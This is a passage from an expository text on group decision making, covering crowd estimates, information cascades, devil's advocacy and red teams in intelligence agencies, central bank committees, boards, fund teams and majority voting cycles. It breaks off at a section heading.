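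Something similar probably affected the Zurich results. The arithmetic mean shown to students in one condition was usually too high, while the group's geometric mean was too low. Moving toward the arithmetic mean therefore raised the geometric mean toward the truth, and the group's error fell slightly in that condition. *Crowd control* found that people gave more weight to others' estimates when these were higher than their own, which is another reason for an upward shift.

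Skew in the initial guesses can also change which kind of network works best. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Decentralized influence produced less error when guesses followed a bell curve, but centralized influence did better when there was a long tail of high guesses.

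Giving one randomly chosen person extra influence can protect a group's estimate from an outlier. Suppose the truth is 120, nine people guess 100 and one guesses 2,000, for an average of 290. If the group gives one random person's guess a weight of one-third and the average a weight of two-thirds, it will usually settle on about 227, which is closer to the truth. But there is a one-in-ten chance that the person chosen is the outlier, in which case the group will settle on 860.

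In this comparison, the estimate made under centralized influence is closer to the truth 90% of the time, but its expected squared error is more than twice as large (65,000 compared with 28,900). Almaatouq and colleagues used the chance of being closer to the truth as the measure in their theoretical model, and they acknowledge that other measures can lead to different conclusions. Squared error is the better measure for a group if one huge mistake would be disastrous.

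Their reanalysis also treats any interaction as a move toward centralized influence, because some people are more persuasive or stubborn than others. That is plausible, but people can also learn from interacting, and the reanalysis cannot fully separate these effects. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already used a mathematical model to argue that whether influence helps or harms crowds is an "ill-defined" question. In that model, the answer depends on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy.

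### How a network strengthens a weak bias

A group can become more accurate and more biased at the same time. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues showed people 100 blue and green dots for one second and asked which color was more common. Everyone earned money for correct answers. Some also earned a bonus for every dot of one color, whatever they answered, so they had a reason to hope there were many dots of that color.

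Of the experiment's 2,400 participants, some worked alone and others belonged to eight-person networks whose members were replaced in successive waves. Before answering, each new member learned how many people in the previous wave had chosen the majority color.

| Participants | Chose the color that earned a bonus | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with bonus | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| In networks, with bonus | 61.8% | 64.6% |

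People without the bonus serve as a baseline, since the researchers assigned them a color in the same way. They chose their assigned color 52.6% of the time when working alone and 51.2% of the time in networks. The bonus therefore created a bias of 3.6 points in people working alone and 10.6 points in networks, making the bias 7 points larger in networks.

Hardy and colleagues explain this with a model in which people don't allow for the bias in others' answers. Suppose each wave adds 6 points of bias to half of the previous wave's total. The total is 6 points in the first wave, 9 in the second and 10.5 in the third, and it levels off at 12. What people actually see in the dots accumulates in the same way, which is why accuracy also rises.

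In a second experiment, everyone in a network earned the bonus for the same color. Bias-aligned choices rose from 54% among people working alone to 56.7% in networks, a smaller increase than in the first experiment. Other networks used an algorithm that estimated each person's bias and gave more weight to answers the network underrepresented. In a network of people who wanted to see green, for example, it would tend to pass on a "blue" answer more often. Bias-aligned choices fell to 54.5% in these networks. Their accuracy was 62.1%, not reliably different from the 63% in ordinary networks.

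The algorithm worked without knowing the right answers, but it needed a model of people's biases and a wider population to compare them with. These are easier to get for a task with colored dots than for a committee whose members all share a bias that nobody has noticed.

### Information cascades

A group can also go wrong when its members have no bias. Suppose an experimenter flips a coin to choose between two urns. The red urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the blue urn holds two blue and one red. People take turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it came from.

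| Person | Private draw | Announcement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Red urn | Only evidence is a red ball |
| 2 | Red | Red urn | Both balls so far are red |
| 3 | Blue | Red urn | Two red balls outweigh one blue |
| 4 | Blue | Red urn | Person 3 would have said red anyway |
| 5 | Blue | Red urn | Same as person 4 |
| 6 | Blue | Red urn | Same as person 4 |

The six people have drawn four blue balls and two red ones, so the odds are 4 to 1 that they are drawing from the blue urn, yet all six say red. Economists call this an information cascade. It begins with the third person, because the others can't tell from that person's announcement which color they drew. Everyone after that faces the same choice and makes it the same way.

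Each person reasons correctly from what they know. If people whose evidence is evenly balanced guess the urn their own ball suggests, a long line of people will eventually settle on the wrong urn 20% of the time. That is better than the 33% error rate of someone who sees only one ball, but adding more people won't bring it below 20%. If they all wrote down their guesses before hearing anyone else's, the majority of a large group would almost always be right.

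Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran an experiment of this kind with payments for correct guesses, and cascades often formed. But Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found in their own experiment that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices better than Bayes' theorem did. In the example, a third person who followed that rule would have said blue. Blue was less likely to be correct given the three draws so far, but the fourth person would have learned about the blue ball.

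## Assigned dissent, devil's advocates and red teams

In an information cascade, one person who reports private evidence against the trend can help everyone who speaks later. People may be reluctant to do this, so some organizations make disagreement somebody's job. In 1587 the Catholic Church began assigning an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the Church ended the traditional role in 1983 but later invited Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against her. Psychologists would call Hitchens's objections authentic dissent and the official's contrived dissent, because the official had to object whatever he believed.

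### How the procedures work

In devil's advocacy, a group drafts a proposal and one member looks for everything wrong with it. If a clothing retailer plans to open 20 stores in a neighboring country, for example, the advocate might point out that the sales forecast relies on a single good year. The group then answers the objections or revises the plan, and can repeat these steps until no serious objections remain. The method mainly helps bring out doubts that members keep to themselves, since an advocate can voice them without seeming disloyal.

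Dialectical inquiry adds a rival plan. The group lists the assumptions behind its proposal, such as that customers want to try on clothes before buying them. A second team assumes the opposite and builds the best plan it can, perhaps to sell only online. In Skills Converged's version, *Brainstorming Exercise Dialectic Inquiry*, both teams present their plans to a review group, and then everyone works out conclusions together. The method counters a one-sided pool of arguments because somebody has to argue for a different choice. Richard Cosier, a management researcher, has suggested that criticism alone could bring the same benefits without a rival plan.

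A red team is a separate group that tries to find out how a plan or an assessment could fail. It attacks the plan as a competitor or an enemy would and reports the weaknesses to the people in charge. A review in Skeptic of Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* lists simulations, vulnerability tests and alternative analyses among the methods. If a retailer were about to open new stores, its red team might play a local rival and work out what would happen if the rival cut prices just before the opening. Because the red team didn't write the plan, it can question assumptions that all the planners share. It loses much of this advantage if its members come from the same department as the planners and learned the business the same way.

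### Groupthink

People often justify these procedures as protection against groupthink. The psychologist Irving Janis used this term in 1972 for a desire for agreement so strong that capable people stop examining their decision properly. He thought it was most likely in close-knit groups with a forceful leader, especially under stress. One of his main examples was the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. According to the textbook chapter *Group Decision Making*, President Kennedy sometimes made his advisers vote aloud on an idea before discussing it.

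Janis based the theory of groupthink on four disastrous decisions and compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Six cases are very few, and he knew how each had turned out before he looked for groupthink. Planners' agreement looks like conformity if their invasion fails but like teamwork if it succeeds. Experiments only weakly support the theory, and according to the same chapter, some scholars doubt its importance in real decisions.

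Groups can also agree on a bad choice without any pressure to conform. In the earlier hidden-profile example, the hiring committee chose the weaker candidate because the facts that happened to come up favored that candidate. A devil's advocate who knew only what everyone else knew might not have helped.

The case for assigned dissent doesn't depend on Janis being right, and some of the research is older than his theory. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since Richard Mason's 1969 work on dialectical inquiry.

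### Better plans, less acceptance

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both procedures with a consensus approach, in which members discuss a problem until they agree. Fjermestad cites their experiment as evidence that structured conflict can improve decisions.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, made the same comparison with middle managers working on strategic planning. Groups that used either procedure made better decisions than consensus groups, and their members reported rethinking their assumptions more. But they were less willing to accept their group's decision, which could matter in a company, where the same managers may have to carry out the plan. With practice, groups made better decisions, reacted more favorably and needed less time.

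Another paper from that year suggests that the procedures help groups use what their members already know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that consensus groups' recommendations were no better than their members' average. Groups using either procedure did beat that average, which is only weak synergy.

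It is less clear which procedure works better. Schweiger and colleagues found no difference between the two among their managers. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy led to better assumptions but took longer. An experiment with 12 or 13 groups per procedure can reliably detect only differences of more than a standard deviation, so it could easily miss a moderate advantage for either one.

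Fjermestad's review found that case studies in organizations favored dialectical inquiry, while experiments favored devil's advocacy. The case studies mostly involved practicing managers and the experiments mostly students, and only the organizations had real leaders directing the process. Dialectical inquiry, which involves building a full rival plan, may be more useful to people who know the business well. But a case study usually can't show what the same managers would have decided without the procedure, so the experiments are better evidence of cause and effect.

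Neither kind of study shows directly that assigned dissent reduces a bias. A group could write a better plan because it spent longer on it or noticed a missing cost, and still be just as overconfident about the result. To find out, researchers would need to measure the bias in groups with and without an advocate, giving both the same amount of time.

### When people believe the dissenter

Nemeth doubted that playing a role could have the same effect as real disagreement. In her first experiment on this, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation, with options ranging from "$1 to $75,000" to more than $525,000. Everyone initially favored less than $150,000.

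The messages participants received were in fact prewritten. Two of the other members always seemed to agree with the participant. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award. The arguments for a high award were always the same, but participants were told either that they reflected the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides more evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position. Hearing objections from someone playing a part may have made them feel they had dealt with the other side.

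Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate's real opinion mattered. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Some advocates argued against their known opinion, some argued for it, and others kept their opinion hidden. These differences had no detectable effect. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when the dissenter was not playing an assigned role.

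One reason to discount an advocate is that she will object whether the plan is good or bad. A colleague's sincere disagreement is some evidence of a problem, but an advocate's is not, so only her arguments count. However, this can't fully explain the second experiment's results, because some participants knew that the advocate believed what she was arguing. Nemeth's explanation is that role-playing shows none of the courage of real dissent. She also points out that people can't change the position of someone who is playing a role, so they may treat the discussion differently.

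The sincere dissenter in the second experiment was an accomplice working from a script, so her effect depended on whether participants thought she was speaking for herself. A manager can't create that belief by appointing someone to disagree.

These results are compatible with the better plans in Schweiger's experiments. Nemeth measured people's thoughts and ideas after they had read scripted objections, while Schweiger had managers produce a strategy together. A devil's advocate might improve a plan by finding specific faults in it, even if the criticism inspires less original thinking than sincere dissent would. Having more ideas doesn't guarantee a less biased decision, although the more balanced thinking in Nemeth's first experiment is promising.

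An organization can choose group members who already disagree, though it can't order people to disagree sincerely. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hidden-profile task and found that groups whose members disagreed beforehand solved it more often.

### Combining real and assigned dissent

In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) tested whether authentic and contrived dissent reduce escalation. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used these answers to form groups of three whose members either shared a preference or had different ones. In some groups of each kind, one member played devil's advocate, while the rest of the groups held an unstructured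 discussion.

Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate. This suggests that an advocate works best when someone in the group already has doubts, perhaps because the procedure encourages members to keep pressing objections they really hold. When everyone agrees, the advocate has to argue a case nobody believes, and the others can treat it as an exercise.

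The advocate may also support a lone dissenter. In the earlier example of four-person groups where a correct member needs a supporter, giving every lone correct member an effective ally would raise the success rate from 35% to 76%. An ally could also be valuable in the sunk-cost experiment by Smith's team, where majorities had a lot of power.

The effect of disagreement alone is harder to assess in this design because the researchers couldn't assign people's opinions at random. A group that unanimously prefers the failing option starts out more committed to it than a divided group does, so it could end up more committed even if the discussion has no effect. Comparing divided groups with and without an advocate avoids this problem, provided that advocates were assigned to groups at random.

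If devil's advocates were used routinely, many would also be assigned to groups whose members already agree. If 70% of people prefer one of two options, 37% of randomly formed groups of three will be unanimous from the start. The share would probably be higher in a company whose leaders choose colleagues who think like them.

Greitemeyer and colleagues also discuss whether the groups' behavior was rational. As with other remedies for escalation, the risk is that groups will abandon good projects as well as bad ones.

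### When a challenge does more harm than good

The same problem arises whenever an advocate opposes a majority that is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advocate reverses 20% of wrong majority decisions and 5% of right ones. The advocate corrects eight decisions and spoils three if the majority is right 60 times out of 100, but corrects two and spoils four or five if it is right 90 times out of 100. Corrections and new errors are equal when the majority is right 80% of the time.

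After US intelligence agencies failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, asked his staff to find a regular way of challenging the consensus (Marchio, 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*). George Carver, a senior official, objected that although majorities are sometimes wrong, it would be rash to assume they always are.

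Other officials worried about time and credibility. Some reports had very tight deadlines. One critic thought playing the role would push advocates toward extreme positions, partly because everyone knew they were acting. Another asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an alternative that the analysts had no reason to believe.

A compromise proposed in 1975 would have reserved devil's advocates for reports that were unusually important or controversial, or where a mistake could do serious damage. This makes sense even if the majority is usually right, because preventing one disaster can be worth several unnecessary delays. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal. Colby's staff had already noticed that managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to change anything.

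### Red teams in intelligence agencies

In 1976 the US government had outside experts compete with its own analysts on three questions about the Soviet Union. According to Marchio, the outside teams on missile accuracy and air defenses worked constructively with the analysts. The team on Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long attack on the analysts' work, and the attack was promptly leaked. Work on the technical questions may have gone better because evidence could settle more of the disagreements, but the teams also differed in their members and leaders.

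Two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA's director ordered the creation of a small unit, the Red Cell, to challenge conventional thinking. A 2004 law required the new director of national intelligence to conduct "red team analysis". Marchio considers the Red Cell a success, but such judgments rest on little measurement.

Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, examined methods for challenging analysts' thinking, including devil's advocacy. In interviews in 2014, they found that none of the agencies routinely measured whether these methods improved analysis. The few relevant studies were old and had mixed results, and some academic research suggested that devil's advocacy could increase confidence in the preferred explanation.

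In a small sample of intelligence reports, those that used structured methods generally considered a broader range of outcomes. But analysts may have chosen the methods for questions that were already more open, and considering more outcomes doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. Many analysts found the methods too time-consuming, though supporters replied that using them early could save time on editing and coordination later.

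A devil's advocate unit can give the right warning without changing the decision, as happened in Israel. The Israeli military set up its unit after the 1973 war. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* cites a television report that the head of the unit warned four times in the three weeks before October 7, 2023, that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, senior officials ignored two written assessments, and the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff by then.

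The value of the warnings at the time depended on how often the unit raised false alarms, even if ignoring them looks inexcusable in hindsight. Suppose an enemy is preparing an attack in 2% of months, and a unit warns of 90% of these attacks. If the unit also warns in half of the months without one because its job is to disagree, a warning raises the probability of an attack to only about 3.5%. If it warns in just 5% of those months, a warning raises the probability to about 27%.

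An agency could estimate these rates by recording every challenge and what happened afterward. It could also assign a red team to a random half of its forecasts and compare their Brier scores with those of the other half. Attacks are too rare for this test, but the agency could use forecasts of more frequent events, such as elections and changes in military deployments.

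## Monetary policy committees, company boards and fund teams

Organizations rarely choose at random whether a committee or an individual makes a decision, so their records are hard to interpret. In May 1997, for example, a committee at the Bank of England took over setting British interest rates from one person, the chancellor of the exchequer. The Bank gained its independence at the same time, so any improvement in policy could have come from taking the decision away from a politician. No one knows what the committee's members would have decided alone, either.

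Organizations also choose when to use a committee, which can distort comparisons between them. If an investment company gives its boldest strategies to single managers and its cautious ones to teams, the teams will look moderate even if working together has no effect. Central banks offer few comparisons because most use committees. *Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005) cites a survey in which 79 of 88 central banks used some form of committee to set policy.

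### Running an economy in the laboratory

Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, avoided both problems by having the same students manage a simulated economy alone and in groups. Blinder had been vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, where he came to think that committees were slow to change course.

Each quarter, players saw the unemployment rate *U* and the inflation rate π, and then set an interest rate *i*. The computer worked out the next quarter from two equations:

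*U*ₜ − 5 = 0.6(*U*ₜ₋₁ − 5) + 0.3(*i*ₜ₋₁ − πₜ₋₁ − 5) − *G*ₜ + *e*ₜ

πₜ = 0.4πₜ₋₁ + 0.3πₜ₋₂ + 0.2πₜ₋₃ + 0.1πₜ₋₄ − 0.5(*U*ₜ₋₁ − 5) + *w*ₜ

Raising the interest rate increases unemployment a quarter later, and higher unemployment lowers inflation a quarter after that. The terms *e* and *w* are random noise. *G* starts at zero and, at some point in the first ten quarters, moves permanently to 0.3 or −0.3. If it rises and the students leave the interest rate alone, inflation keeps climbing. The students didn't know the equations, so they had to work out from noisy data whether a lasting change had occurred.

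Players earned 100 points for a perfect quarter. They lost 10 points for each percentage point by which unemployment differed from 5%, and another 10 for each point by which inflation differed from 2%. They also lost 10 points whenever they changed the interest rate, a penalty meant to discourage needless changes.

In games lasting 20 quarters, 20 groups of five students averaged 88.3 points, compared with 85.3 when the same students played alone. Groups made their first interest rate change in the wrong direction in 9.5% of games, compared with 15.7% for individuals.

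Practice explains some of the gap. Students played ten games alone, ten as a group, ten more alone and ten more as a group, so they were alone when they played as complete beginners. Individual scores rose by 3.2% between the first set and the second, to an average of about 87. Groups scored only about 1.5 points higher than that, although the students may have improved partly by learning from their groups.

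Groups were no slower than individuals. They first changed the interest rate an average of 2.30 quarters after the shock, compared with 2.45 for individuals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The delay is measured in quarters because the amount of data they waited for matters more for monetary policy than how long they talked.

The voting rule made little difference either. Groups scored 88.0 when three of the five members could decide and 88.6 when all five had to agree. In an earlier experiment with the same design but a simpler task, Blinder and Morgan noticed that once three or four members agreed, the others almost always went along immediately, so requiring unanimity would do little to protect a minority opinion.

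### How much came from voting

Lombardelli and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 170 students at the London School of Economics, in 34 committees of five. Each member entered a preferred interest rate, and the computer set the rate at the median. The scoring was harsher, and players lost 40 points for each point by which output or inflation missed its target. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. Individuals improved with practice, but still averaged 51 in their last four games.

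Lombardelli and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to committees outvoting their worst players. They attribute the rest to members learning from one another, because committees scored 12.9 points more than their median player did alone in the last four games.

That comparison probably overstates the effect of learning. If five players each make one terrible decision, all in different quarters, then every player, including the median one, spoils a game when playing alone, but the median vote is never terrible. A better baseline would be a nominal group, in which the computer takes the median vote of five people who can't see each other's choices.

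Discussion did not measurably improve committees' scores, which were 67 when members could talk and 69 when they could only see one another's votes. Lombardelli and colleagues caution that real policy is more complex, so central bankers may gain more from talking.

These experiments mostly measured performance, but one result may concern a bias. Among individuals, 92% moved interest rates around more than a near-optimal rule would have, compared with 9% of committees. A median of five votes is steadier than a single vote even if every member overreacts, because one extreme vote rarely decides the outcome, so the difference may not mean that individuals overreacted more than committee members did. The rule also may not be the right standard, because it responded to the lasting shock without having to detect it, whereas the participants had to detect it themselves.

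Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the Princeton experiment with 252 students at Berkeley. Groups scored 86.6 and individuals 81.1. After allowing for members' ability, groups of eight scored about 1.3 points higher than groups of four, a difference of borderline significance. In about half of the groups, the member with the highest individual score became the leader, announced the group's decisions and broke ties. These leaders had outscored their colleagues by an average of 10.8 points, yet their groups did no better than groups without a leader.

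### Dissent at the Federal Reserve

Leaders of real policy committees can have far more power. Blinder and Morgan cite an estimate that the views of Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, counted about as much as those of the rest of its policy committee combined. At the Bank of England, by contrast, the governor has sometimes been outvoted. Both committees make group decisions, but they work very differently.

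The Federal Reserve's policy committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, has seven governors in Washington and 12 presidents of regional banks, five of whom vote at a time. According to Calomiris (2020), presidents dissented 241 times between 1957 and 2013 and governors 208 times. But governors cast only four of the 76 dissents after 1993. Their rate fell from about 5.5 dissents a year to 0.2, while the presidents' rate fell only from 4.6 to 3.6.

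Calomiris argues that members now settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. If so, a nearly unanimous vote is weak evidence that members agreed beforehand. Which members stopped dissenting also matters, because 78% of presidents' dissents were for tighter policy, compared with 28% of governors'. If governors also stopped pressing their objections in private, the committee would hear fewer arguments for keeping rates low.

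Public disagreement can be useful to outsiders. Gerlach cites studies of the Bank of England and Sweden's central bank in which the distribution of votes helped forecast later changes in interest rates.

### What happened when members learned of the transcripts

The Federal Reserve had taped its policy meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, its chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept written transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Members had spoken for years believing their words were private, and suddenly had to assume that everything they said would become public.

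In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared meetings in the four years before and after this discovery. They followed the 19 members serving at the time and used an algorithm to identify the topics each one discussed.

Publication could make members prepare better because outsiders would judge their work, or it could make them avoid saying anything that might look foolish. Both pressures should be stronger for newer members, who have less of a reputation to rely on. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared how newer and more experienced members changed, which removes the effect of anything that altered everyone's behavior equally, such as a recession.

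The table gives the results for the part of the meeting in which members debate what to do about interest rates. The last column shows the additional change for a new member compared with a colleague who has 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. Both columns are percentages of the average before the discovery.

| Policy debate | Average change | Additional change for new members |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | +17%* |
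| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |

*Not statistically significant.

Members spoke at greater length but questioned one another less, as if reading from prepared remarks. New members also kept to a narrower range of topics. Using a statistical model to predict disagreement from members' choice of topics, Hansen and colleagues estimated that new members were about three percentage points less likely to disagree with Greenspan. The difference was not significant when they instead used an existing record of the disagreements members had voiced.

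Earlier in each meeting, when members describe the state of the economy, the effect on new members looked more like better preparation. Relative to experienced colleagues, they cited more data and raised a wider variety of topics than before. They may have felt freer to differ because Greenspan spoke little in this part, whereas he opened the policy debate with his own recommendation.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation outweighed conformity, because new members became more influential. They measured influence by how closely a member's topics matched those that others discussed later. New members' influence on the committee's next policy debate rose by 0.8% to 5.5% relative to that of experienced members, depending on the measure of similarity.

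Conformity could produce the same result, though. Policy debates often return to the same topics, so a member who keeps to what everyone is already talking about will seem to predict the next debate. Conformity is a weaker explanation for the finding that new members' comments on the economy better matched the policy debate later the same day, because those comments had become less like their colleagues'. The match increased by between 1.8% and 6.7%. Even if this increase reflects real influence, it doesn't show that interest-rate decisions improved, as Hansen and colleagues acknowledge.

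### Boards and overconfident executives

A company's board can overrule its chief executive, but it doesn't always do so when the executive is overconfident. In a 2008 study, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they kept too much of their own wealth in the company, for example by holding stock options long after they could have cashed them in at a profit. These executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition, although all of them had boards. Some boards may have blocked even worse deals, but the study covered only completed acquisitions.

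A change in US rules provided a better test. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, stock exchanges began requiring most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Suman Banerjee, Mark Humphery-Jenner and Vikram Nanda reported in 2015 that companies with overconfident chief executives invested less, took less risk and performed better after the change. Companies that had already met the requirements did not show these effects.

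This suggests that independent directors can restrain an overconfident executive. Other reforms of the same period, such as stricter financial controls, might explain some of the effect. The study also compares more independent boards with less independent ones, so it doesn't show how an executive would behave with no board, or whether directors are overconfident themselves.

### Fund managers alone and in teams

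Mutual funds offer a more direct comparison because some have one manager and others have a team. In *Is a Team Different from the Sum of its Parts?*, Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi (2010) analysed 12,339 yearly observations of US stock funds from 1994 to 2003, 61% of them from funds with a single manager.

They mainly measured how far a fund's investment style departed from that of similar funds. They estimated how strongly each fund's monthly returns followed the whole market, small companies, cheap stocks and recent winners. They then divided the distance between each estimate and that year's average for similar funds by the typical distance, so the average fund scores 1. For exposure to the market, single managers scored 1.04 and teams 0.94. The gaps for the other three styles were between 9% and 15%.

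Teams also had less extreme returns. Single managers ran 74.7% of the funds in the top 1% for returns and 73.9% of those in the bottom 1%, compared with 65.8% of those in the middle 60%.

The differences in style may be partly due to random error, which is large because Bär and colleagues estimated four exposures from only 12 monthly returns. The error is probably larger for funds that make big bets on particular stocks, which would make their style look more extreme than it was. The evidence that teams concentrated less in particular industries is more convincing, because it comes directly from the stocks the funds held. On a measure that is zero for a fund with the same mix of industries as the market, single managers averaged 6.8% and teams 5.7%.

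Fund companies chose which funds to give to teams, and the share run by teams rose from about 12% to 52% over the decade. The differences between team-run and solo-run funds remained after controlling for each fund's age, size, trading and fees. These controls can't rule out that bold managers preferred to work alone, or that companies formed teams when they wanted a steadier fund.

Moderation also didn't bring higher returns. In *Risk management and team-managed mutual funds*, Bär, Ciccotello and Ruenzi (2010) found that team funds had more consistent styles but slightly lower risk-adjusted returns. *To Group or Not to Group* notes that most earlier studies found no overall performance gain from teams.

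### Moderate decisions and polarization

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira found a similar pattern in bets on when the ice will break up in Alaska. Bär and colleagues report that groups made less extreme bets than individuals in that study. The bets involve real money and an outcome nobody can influence. But people choose whether to join a group, so the difference might arise because cautious people are more likely to join one.

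Even without discussion, averaging could also make the groups' bets more moderate. Suppose the ice usually breaks up around May 1, and three friends favor April 20, May 1 and May 9. Their separate guesses are about six days from the usual date on average, but the average of those dates, April 30, is only one day from it.

Based on their study of fund teams, Bär and colleagues reject the laboratory finding that discussion makes groups more extreme. But both findings can be true, because the polarization experiments compared each group's opinions with those its own members held earlier, while the fund study compared teams with other people who worked alone.

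Suppose that, deciding alone, one manager would hold 6 percentage points less in technology stocks than the market does, another 4 points more and a third 8 points more. Their positions are on average 6 points away from the market, and their average position is 2 points above it. If discussion moves the team to 4 points above the market, it has doubled the members' average leaning, but the team's position is still more moderate than a typical member's.

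If three managers had independent opinions and averaged them, their typical distance from the average style would be 42% smaller than a single manager's. Bär and colleagues found gaps of 9% to 15%. Polarization could have reduced the moderation, but so could a dominant member or colleagues who already thought alike. Random error in the style estimates would also make the gap look smaller.

Two other results from the fund study give mixed support to averaging. Larger teams were more moderate, as expected if members' opinions partly cancel out. But teams with more diverse members were not clearly more moderate, although Bär and colleagues had argued that averaging should have more effect when opinions differ. This may be because age and education are poor guides to what a manager wants to buy. A fund company could test this by asking each manager to write down a preferred portfolio before the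 team meets.

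## Whether consistent members make a consistent group

A group can have inconsistent preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three partners in a small firm are deciding whether to rent a large office, a small office or none.

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | Large | Small | None |
| Paul | Small | None | Large |
| Vera | None | Large | Small |

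Vera thinks a small office would be too cramped to be worth having. The partners vote on two options at a time. Nina and Vera prefer the large office to the small one, Nina and Paul prefer the small office to none, and Paul and Vera prefer none to the large one. The firm therefore prefers large to small, small to none, and none to large. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, in the same work as his jury theorem.

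A cycle can cost the firm money. Suppose it has no office, and a landlord charges a $1,000 fee for each change to the lease. One majority votes to pay the fee for a small office, a different majority votes to pay it again for a large one, and a third majority votes to pay it again to give up the office. The firm has spent $3,000 and again has no office, although each partner voted for only two of the three changes.

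Partners who foresee the whole sequence can avoid most of the loss. If the landlord will make only these three offers, moving from the small office to the large one means ending up with no office and paying two more fees. Nina and Paul both prefer keeping the small office to that outcome, so they vote against the move, even though Nina has to vote against her favorite option. The firm then pays only one fee.

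### How common cycles are

Suppose each partner is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, which makes 6³, or 216, combinations. Six of these combinations assign the three rankings in the table to the partners and produce a cycle, and another six produce a cycle in the opposite direction. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12/216, or 1/18.

For a large group, the chance of a cycle is about 8.8%. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, credits this result to a 1952 paper by Georges-Théodule Guilbaud and gives a short derivation. Suppose the group votes on whether it prefers large to small, small to none, and none to large. There is a cycle if the majority gives the same answer to all three questions, so that all three pairs of answers match. Otherwise, exactly one pair matches. If *P* is the probability of a cycle, the average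 number of matching pairs is therefore 1 + 2*P*.

An individual's answers to any two of these questions match in only two of the six rankings, which is a correlation of −1/3. In a large group, the margins of the votes follow a bell curve with the same correlation, so two majority answers match with probability

1 − arccos(−1/3)/π ≈ 0.392

With three pairs, the average number of matches is about 1.175. Setting this equal to 1 + 2*P* gives *P* ≈ 0.088.

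The more options a group has, the less likely one of them is to beat every other in a head-to-head vote. For very large groups, *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) lists the chance as 91% with three options, 75% with five and 51% with ten.

Real preferences aren't random, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, even small systematic departures from this assumption can make cycles much less likely. Still, Harrison-Trainor cites the political scientist William Riker's argument that amendments to a 1953 US farm spending bill formed a cycle.

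### Why a shared scale prevents cycles

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority cycles can't occur if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in a line so that each member likes options less the further they are from that member's favorite in either direction. Nina and Paul's preferences fit the order none, small, large, but Vera's don't, because she likes both ends better than the middle. If she ranked small above large, the partners would prefer small to both alternatives.

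Suppose an odd number of committee members are choosing an interest rate and are ordered by their favorite rates. The median member's favorite beats any higher rate, because that member and everyone who wants a lower rate prefer it, and together they are a majority. It beats any lower rate for the same reason. Removing the winner and repeating the argument with the remaining rates gives a complete ranking without a cycle.

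Discussion might help by getting members to see the options as points on the same scale, even if they still disagree about which point is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence from deliberative polls as consistent with this idea but says that more research is needed. Agreeing on a single scale would be harder for decisions that involve several considerations at once, such as an office's size, price and location.

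### Judges who contradict themselves as a court

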